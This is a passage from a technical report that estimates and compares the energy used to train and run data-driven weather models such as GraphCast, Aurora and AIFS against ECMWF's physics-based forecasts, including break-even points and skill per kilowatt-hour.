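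Another method is to train on coarse data first and fine data afterwards. The same weights can process either grid, and each step takes less arithmetic on the coarse one. Keisler did this, as did Aurora's developers, who fine-tuned their network on a 0.1-degree grid after pre-training. A transformer's step at 0.1 degrees takes 6.25 times the arithmetic of one at 0.25 degrees, so a run with 90% of its steps at 0.25 degrees and the rest at 0.1 would take about a quarter of the arithmetic of one entirely at 0.1 degrees.

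It is less clear how much skill a network keeps when it trains on coarse-grid data first and on fine-grid data only in a short final stage. The fine grid contains small-scale weather that the coarse grid averages away, so the network has to learn it in that final stage. Measuring how much skill is lost would require training the same network on fine data from the start, which is the computation the method is meant to avoid.

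## Training energy set against a year of forecasts and against physics-based models

One run of a physics-based model uses thousands of times as much energy as one data-driven forecast. Training a data-driven model can therefore save energy overall if enough of its forecasts replace physics-based ones. GraphCast would have to replace about 95 to offset its training energy, which takes 24 days at four forecasts a day. If the physics-based model keeps running, as it does at ECMWF, the data-driven model adds to total energy use.

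### The break-even point

The number of forecasts *n* after which the savings equal the training energy is

$$n=\frac{E_{\text{train}}}{E_{\text{phys}}-E_{\text{data}}}$$

where *E*<sub>train</sub> is the energy used in training, *E*<sub>phys</sub> the energy of one physics-based forecast and *E*<sub>data</sub> the energy of one data-driven forecast. All three must cover the same things, for example the computers without their cooling. Because *E*<sub>data</sub> is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on the other two.

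### Energy of one physics-based forecast

A 15-day run of ECMWF's physics-based model on its 9-kilometre grid takes 46 minutes on 64 nodes of the centre's supercomputer, or 52 minutes if it also writes out its results, according to Rasp and colleagues. Each node is a separate computer with 128 processor cores.

ECMWF's *Virtual computer hall tour* (2026) describes four clusters, each with 1,920 nodes for large parallel jobs. For one cluster, TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists 1,200 kilowatts under a demanding arithmetic test called Linpack. That is 625 watts per node, so one forecast uses about

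$$64\times 0.625\ \text{kW}\times\frac{46}{60}\ \text{h}\approx 31\ \text{kWh}$$

At the world average carbon intensity, this energy use causes about 14 kilograms of emissions. The energy may be a little lower in practice, since weather models rarely load processors as heavily as Linpack does. Each node has two processors, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD Epyc 7742 CPUs Tapped for European Weather-Predicting Supercomputer* rates at 225 watts each. The processors alone would use 22 kilowatt-hours. Both figures leave out cooling, as do the training energies reconstructed earlier.

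*WeatherBench* (2020) reports that a ten-day forecast at 10 kilometres took about an hour on 11,664 cores, which is 2.8 times as many core-hours per forecast day as the newer run. Newer processors probably explain part of the difference. ECMWF also switched the model from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which cut its running time by about 40%. Physics-based forecasting has been getting more efficient too, so comparisons with it go out of date.

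### Energy of one data-driven forecast

Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of forecasting energy for the models they assessed, so they estimated it from running times and rated power. A five-day forecast takes about 0.06 watt-hours with Keisler's model, 0.41 with Pangu-Weather and 1.1 with GraphCast.

Siegert (2026), in *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, has since measured the energy five models use to produce a ten-day forecast on one consumer graphics card. The figures exclude the rest of the computer. One of the models, FastNet, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, is a graph network on a grid of roughly one degree. The other four use the 0.25-degree grid.

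| Model | Parameters (millions) | Passes through the network | Energy in 32-bit arithmetic (Wh) | Energy in 16-bit arithmetic (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet | 62 | 40 | 1.07 | 0.29 |
| FourCastNet | 75 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour network | 277 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SFNO | 289 | 40 | 1.53 | 1.07 |
| Aurora 1.5 | 1,260 | 40 | 18.27 | 5.50 |

The estimate for Pangu-Weather, doubled to cover ten days, is 0.82 watt-hours, close to the measured 0.69 even though the chips differ.

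Parameter count predicts forecasting energy only roughly. FastNet has the fewest parameters and a much coarser grid, but uses more energy than FourCastNet or Pangu-Weather. SFNO and Pangu-Weather have nearly the same number of parameters, yet SFNO uses more than twice the energy, mainly because it takes four times as many steps. Aurora uses by far the most, but part of its 32-bit figure arises because the model did not fit in the card's small memory, so the computer had to keep moving parameters onto the card during the forecast.

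Pangu-Weather's count is also misleading, because 91% of its parameters, by Siegert's count, are in the position tables, which add almost no arithmetic.

Switching to 16-bit arithmetic cut the energy used to make a forecast by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7 and changed the global RMSE by at most 1.4%. The saving is very small for a centre that makes a few forecasts a day. Four Aurora forecasts a day would use about 19 kilowatt-hours less over a year, which is 0.5% of the energy used to train the original Aurora.

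### One year of forecasts

The next table assumes four 15-day forecasts a day, each replacing a physics-based run that uses 31 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the physics-based model would use about 44,800 kilowatt-hours a year. The energy figures for forecasting come from the estimates and measurements above, scaled to 15 days. The AIFS figure is based on the running time in ECMWF (2024), which is under two minutes for a ten-day forecast on one A100.

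| Model | Training (kWh) | One forecast (Wh) | Forecasts to break even | Time to break even | Physics-based energy divided by data-driven energy, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler | 37 | 0.2 | 2 | half a day | 1,200 |
| GraphCast | 2,900 | 3.4 | 95 | 24 days | 15 |
| AIFS | 3,000 | 14 | 98 | 25 days | 15 |
| Aurora | 3,800 | 27 | 124 | 31 days | 12 |
| Pangu-Weather | 62,000 | 1.2 | 2,020 | 17 months | 0.7 |

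In its first year, Pangu-Weather would use about 40% more energy than the physics-based model. The 204-million-parameter transformer that roughly matched GraphCast's accuracy took 54 kilowatt-hours to train, which is less energy than two physics-based runs use.

Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) give an estimate more favourable to data-driven models in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*. Using training and forecasting figures from the literature, they estimate that switching to a data-driven model cuts energy use by a factor of 21 to 1,273 over a year, including training. They note that training uses much more energy than a single physics-based forecast, but that the savings soon make up for it.

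The lower end of that range depends on which physics-based forecast and which models they counted, and their abstract specifies neither. For Pangu-Weather to have a 21-fold advantage with 62,000 kilowatt-hours of training, each physics-based forecast would have to use about 890 kilowatt-hours, as much as 29 of the runs described above. That would be reasonable for an ensemble but not for a single forecast. The range may also leave out one of the extreme cases, because its two ends differ by a factor of 61, while training Pangu-Weather took about 1,700 times as much energy as training Keisler's model.

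Four 15-day runs a day is also more than ECMWF's main single forecast required. In the schedule that Rasp and colleagues describe, two of its daily runs reached ten days and the other two stopped after 3.75 days. On that schedule, the physics-based model would use less than half as much energy, and GraphCast's first-year advantage would fall from 15-fold to about 7-fold.

The break-even point for emissions can also differ from the one for energy. At the 2020 carbon intensities given earlier, if GraphCast were trained on Australian electricity and replaced forecasts run on Swiss electricity, it would take about three years to avoid as many emissions as its training produced.

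### Skill per kilowatt-hour

Colfescu and colleagues add forecast quality to the comparison. Their skill score is

$$\chi=\frac{1}{1+\xi},\qquad \xi=\frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecast}}{\text{mean squared error of climatology}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than climatology (predicting the long-term average for the time of year) scores 0.5. The score uses errors in 500 hPa geopotential forecasts five days ahead in 2020. Dividing the score by the energy of one forecast gives the Energy-Adjusted Skill Score, in skill per kilowatt-hour.

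In the last column, they spread the training energy over one year of four forecasts a day.

| Model | Skill score | Energy of a five-day forecast (kWh) | Skill per kWh, forecasting only | Skill per kWh, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler | 0.849 | 0.000062 | 13,600 | 33 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.886 | 0.00041 | 2,170 | 0.02 |
| GraphCast | 0.900 | 0.0011 | 803 | 0.45 |
| GenCast, 50 forecasts | 0.907 | 0.30 | 3.0 | – |

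Training makes up more than 99% of the year's energy for each of the three models with a figure in the last column. Spread over the year's forecasts, GraphCast's training adds about 2 kilowatt-hours to each one, nearly 2,000 times the energy used to run the forecast. Including training moves Pangu-Weather from second place to third among the three models.

This is compatible with large savings over physics-based forecasting, because one result compares training with a year of forecasts and the other compares it with a physics-based model. In a year, GraphCast uses about 5 kilowatt-hours for 15-day forecasts and 2,900 for training. Its total of about 2,905 is still small compared with the 44,800 used by the physics-based model. A comparison between data-driven models has to include training, which accounts for nearly all the difference in their energy use. Including training has less effect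 on a comparison with a physics-based model if the training run was modest and the forecasts actually replace physics-based ones.

The ratio of skill to energy strongly favours low-energy models. Keisler's skill score is only 6% below GraphCast's, and its forecasts use about one-eighteenth of the energy, so its ratio is 17 times as high. But the difference in forecast quality is larger than the 6% gap in scores. The skill formula implies that Keisler's squared error is 18% of climatology's and GraphCast's is 11%, which makes Keisler's RMSE about 27% higher. ECMWF's physics-based model scores 0.878, between the two, so a centre that replaced it with Keisler's model would get worse forecasts, while one that replaced it with GraphCast would get better ones.

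Predicting climatology every day would score 0.5 and use almost no energy, so its ratio of skill to energy could be higher than that of any real forecast. Colfescu and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a target by itself, because a model with poor forecasts can still score well by using very little energy. Across the weather and climate models in their study, energy varies by about seven orders of magnitude, while skill ranges only from 0.49 to 0.91.

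They recommend starting with the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both skill and energy. If only forecasting energy is counted, all four models in the table are on the front. If training energy is included, Pangu-Weather is no longer on it, because GraphCast is more accurate and used less energy. This is a stronger reason to prefer GraphCast than its higher ratio, since it doesn't depend on how much extra energy a small gain in skill justifies. However, the front is based on skill for a single variable, and it leaves out GraphCast's larger output and how well each model predicts storms.

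### Resolution and hardware

Part of the saving per forecast comes from differences unrelated to neural networks. As Siegert points out, physics-based models also run faster on GPUs. For example, the version of ICON used by Switzerland's weather service runs 5.5 times faster on one GPU than on one CPU. Much of the remaining gap comes from the longer time steps and coarser grids of data-driven models.

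The arithmetic in a physics-based model grows roughly as the number of grid points to the power of 1.5, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. Colfescu and colleagues use this rule for climate models. By that rule, moving from 0.1 to 0.25 degrees would cut the energy of ECMWF's forecast about 16-fold, to 2 kilowatt-hours, and GraphCast would need about a year to break even. If GPUs also cut the forecast's energy by as much as they cut ICON's running time, GraphCast would need more than five years. Running time is only a rough guide to energy, though, and ECMWF hasn't yet moved its whole model to GPUs.

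Whether the coarser run is a fair alternative depends on what users need. GraphCast's large-scale forecasts are more accurate than those of the 9-kilometre model, and Rasp and colleagues expect the physics-based model to be less skilful at 0.25 degrees than at full resolution. Users who need accurate pressure patterns would therefore have to compare GraphCast with the full-resolution run, which uses more energy. GraphCast cannot replace that run for users who need local detail. Rieutord and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion about large savings to low-resolution forecasts.

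### Ensembles

Ensembles increase the energy savings, because each member replaces another physics-based run. ECMWF's operational physics-based ensemble has 51 members, so at 31 kilowatt-hours each it uses about 1,560 kilowatt-hours per 15-day forecast. Training AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's data-driven ensemble model, used an estimated 13,500 kilowatt-hours. Replacing nine physics-based ensemble forecasts would save that much energy, which would take just over two days at four forecasts a day.

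Ensembles also increase the share of energy that goes into forecasting. Running 51 members four times a day for a year would take about 250 kilowatt-hours with GraphCast, or 8% of the combined energy for training and forecasting. With Aurora it would take about 2,000 kilowatt-hours in 32-bit arithmetic, or 35%. Using 16-bit arithmetic would reduce Aurora's forecasting energy to about 600 kilowatt-hours.

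For GenCast, forecasting can use more device-hours than training within a year. Each ensemble member takes about eight minutes on one TPU, so a 50-member ensemble takes 6.7 device-hours. The survey by Mozaffari and colleagues lists a training run of 3,840 device-hours, which is enough for 576 ensembles, or 144 days of forecasts at four ensembles a day. After a year, forecasting would account for 72% of GenCast's device-hours. This result is less sensitive to the unknown power of the TPU v5, because training and forecasting used the same kind of chip, but it depends on the survey's training time being correct.

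GenCast uses so much energy because it is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast by running the network repeatedly. *Diffusion-LAM* (Larsson, Landelius and colleagues, 2025) presents a regional diffusion model with 63.8 million parameters. It runs its network 39 times for every three-hour step, while an ordinary model with the same number of parameters would run it once. Larsson and colleagues avoided multi-step rollouts in training because these would have taken too much computation. The 99% figure therefore applies to the three models that Colfescu and colleagues calculated it for, but not to data-driven models in general.

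### Retraining and shared models

Training GraphCast from scratch every month would use 34,800 kilowatt-hours a year, most of what the single physics-based forecasts use. Retraining more often than every 24 days would use more energy than replacing those forecasts with GraphCast saves.

No centre seems to retrain that often. The first major version of AIFS was in service for about 15 months. At four forecasts a day over that period, 3,000 kilowatt-hours of training would come to about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per forecast. Fine-tuning uses even less energy for smaller updates. Adapting GraphCast to Canadian data took 250 kilowatt-hours, which it would save in nine single forecasts compared with a physics-based model. Exploratory runs have a larger effect on the total. If development took ten times as much energy as the final run, GraphCast would need about eight months of forecasting to save as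 much energy as it had used.

Sharing a trained model shortens these times. If ten centres each replaced four physics-based runs a day with GraphCast, they would need less than three days to save the energy used in the original training, and fine-tuning at each centre would add about two more days. NOAA, for example, uses a fine-tuned Google DeepMind model, although it also runs a physics-based ensemble.

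ECMWF and Norway's weather service are extending this idea to individual users. Carton de Wiart, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe Forecast-in-a-Box, which lets people run a trained model themselves and produce only the forecasts they need. They say it greatly reduces computing and energy use and avoids producing large amounts of unused data. The saving will depend on how many people run nearly identical forecasts separately instead of downloading one.

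*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) raises a similar concern about open AI models in general. When each run takes fewer resources, people may adapt and run shared models more often, and almost nobody measures the combined energy use of the resulting versions. The paper proposes building energy measurement into common training and inference software and showing the totals on public dashboards.

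### Dependence on physics-based systems

Almost all data-driven forecasts still start from an analysis that a physics-based system produces. If both kinds of forecast need the same analysis, its energy cancels out of the break-even formula, because switching models doesn't avoid it, but it reduces the proportional saving. Suppose the analysis took as much energy as one physics-based forecast, 31 kilowatt-hours. GraphCast's total per forecast, including a year's share of training, would be about 33 kilowatt-hours, compared with 61 for the physics-based system, so the saving would shrink from 15-fold to less than twofold.

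One analysis can serve a whole ensemble, so the energy it adds to each forecast is often smaller than in this example. Models that work directly from observations could eventually remove the need for an analysis, but they are still experimental.

Producing ERA5 took as much computing as about 83,000 physics-based forecasts. At 31 kilowatt-hours each, that is about 2.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 41 times the energy used to train Pangu-Weather. If all of that energy were counted against a single data-driven model, the model would have to replace four single physics-based forecasts a day for 57 years to break even. This test is too strict because ERA5 has so many other uses, but it would become more relevant if ECMWF produced a new reanalysis mainly to train data-driven models.

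Physics-based models can also need a lot of one-off computing. Colfescu and colleagues note that each tuning experiment takes as much computing as running the model. ECMWF has updated its physics-based model about once or twice a year. Testing an update on one 15-day forecast for every day of a year would use about 11,200 kilowatt-hours, almost four times the energy of training GraphCast. Modellers rarely add up the computing and energy used for this work. Some of the work will continue even if forecasts become fully data-driven, as long as those forecasts need a physics-based analysis.

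### Energy claims for operational models

Energy claims from developers and forecasting centres usually cover only the forecasts, not the training. In 2022, Pathak and colleagues estimated that FourCastNet used 24,000 times less energy than ECMWF's physics-based model for a one-day forecast with 100 members. Adjusting for FourCastNet's coarser grid, about 30 kilometres against 18 for the physics-based model, reduced the factor to 12,000. The comparison left out training and used a supercomputer that ECMWF has since replaced. Pathak and colleagues presented it as an illustration of orders of magnitude, not a definitive comparison.

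Larsson and colleagues say that training FourCastNet takes about as much energy as one ten-day physics-based forecast with 50 members. Their comparison now looks conservative, because such a forecast would use about 1,000 kilowatt-hours on ECMWF's current machine, compared with an estimated 290 for the original FourCastNet training run.

ECMWF claims that its own operational data-driven model cuts the energy used per forecast by a factor of about 1,000. The figure appears in Clare's slides of February 2026 and in ECMWF's slides on Forecast-in-a-Box that May. It excludes training, and the slides list ERA5 separately as a one-off item. The slides also give 180,000 billing units for a physics-based forecast and 0.3 for a data-driven one, a ratio of 600,000, but billing units measure computer use on very different machines and do not convert directly into energy.

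The claimed 1,000-fold energy saving is plausible. A ten-day physics-based forecast would use about 20 kilowatt-hours, roughly 2,200 times the 0.009 or so that AIFS would use by the rated-power method. Counting the rest of the GPU server would bring the ratio closer to 1,000. But when a year's share of AIFS training energy is included, the saving for single 15-day forecasts is only about 15-fold.

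These ratios do not measure a centre's total energy use. At ECMWF, most of that use would remain even if data-driven forecasts replaced all the physics-based ensembles. ECMWF says its supercomputer and the cooling for it account for about 95% of its energy consumption, but the centre and its member states also use the machine for research. At the power measured in the Linpack benchmark, the machine's four clusters would use about 42 million kilowatt-hours a year. Four 51-member physics-based ensembles a day would use about 2.3 million, or 5% of that, even if every run reached 15 days.

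### Cheaper forecasts and more forecasts

So far, ECMWF has added data-driven forecasts without replacing physics-based ones. It is still developing the physics-based model, and *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes improvements in the next version. Until May 2026, ECMWF also ran four outside models every day for comparison with AIFS. A forecast that replaces nothing saves no energy, so it never offsets the energy used in training. The new forecasts may still be worth their energy because they are more accurate.

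When a new method saves computing time, centres may use that time to produce better forecasts, a rebound effect that Colfescu and colleagues warn about. ECMWF has already done this with its physics-based model, using the time saved by switching to 32-bit arithmetic to increase the ensemble's vertical levels from 91 to 137. In 2024, ECMWF asked computer suppliers what it would take to run the ensemble on a grid of about 4 kilometres instead of 9. By the grid-point rule above, each member would use roughly eight times as much energy.

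Running more data-driven forecasts is unlikely, on its own, to cancel the energy saved by replacing physics-based ones, because one physics-based run uses as much energy as about 9,000 GraphCast forecasts. Extra training could cancel the savings much more easily. Training GraphCast 15 times would use as much energy as a year of single physics-based forecasts. The comparison of five designs by Yu and colleagues used about 116,000 kilowatt-hours, more than those forecasts would use in two and a half years. In 2024, ECMWF reported that training already took up most of the computing time on its own GPUs, and it expected the demand to grow.
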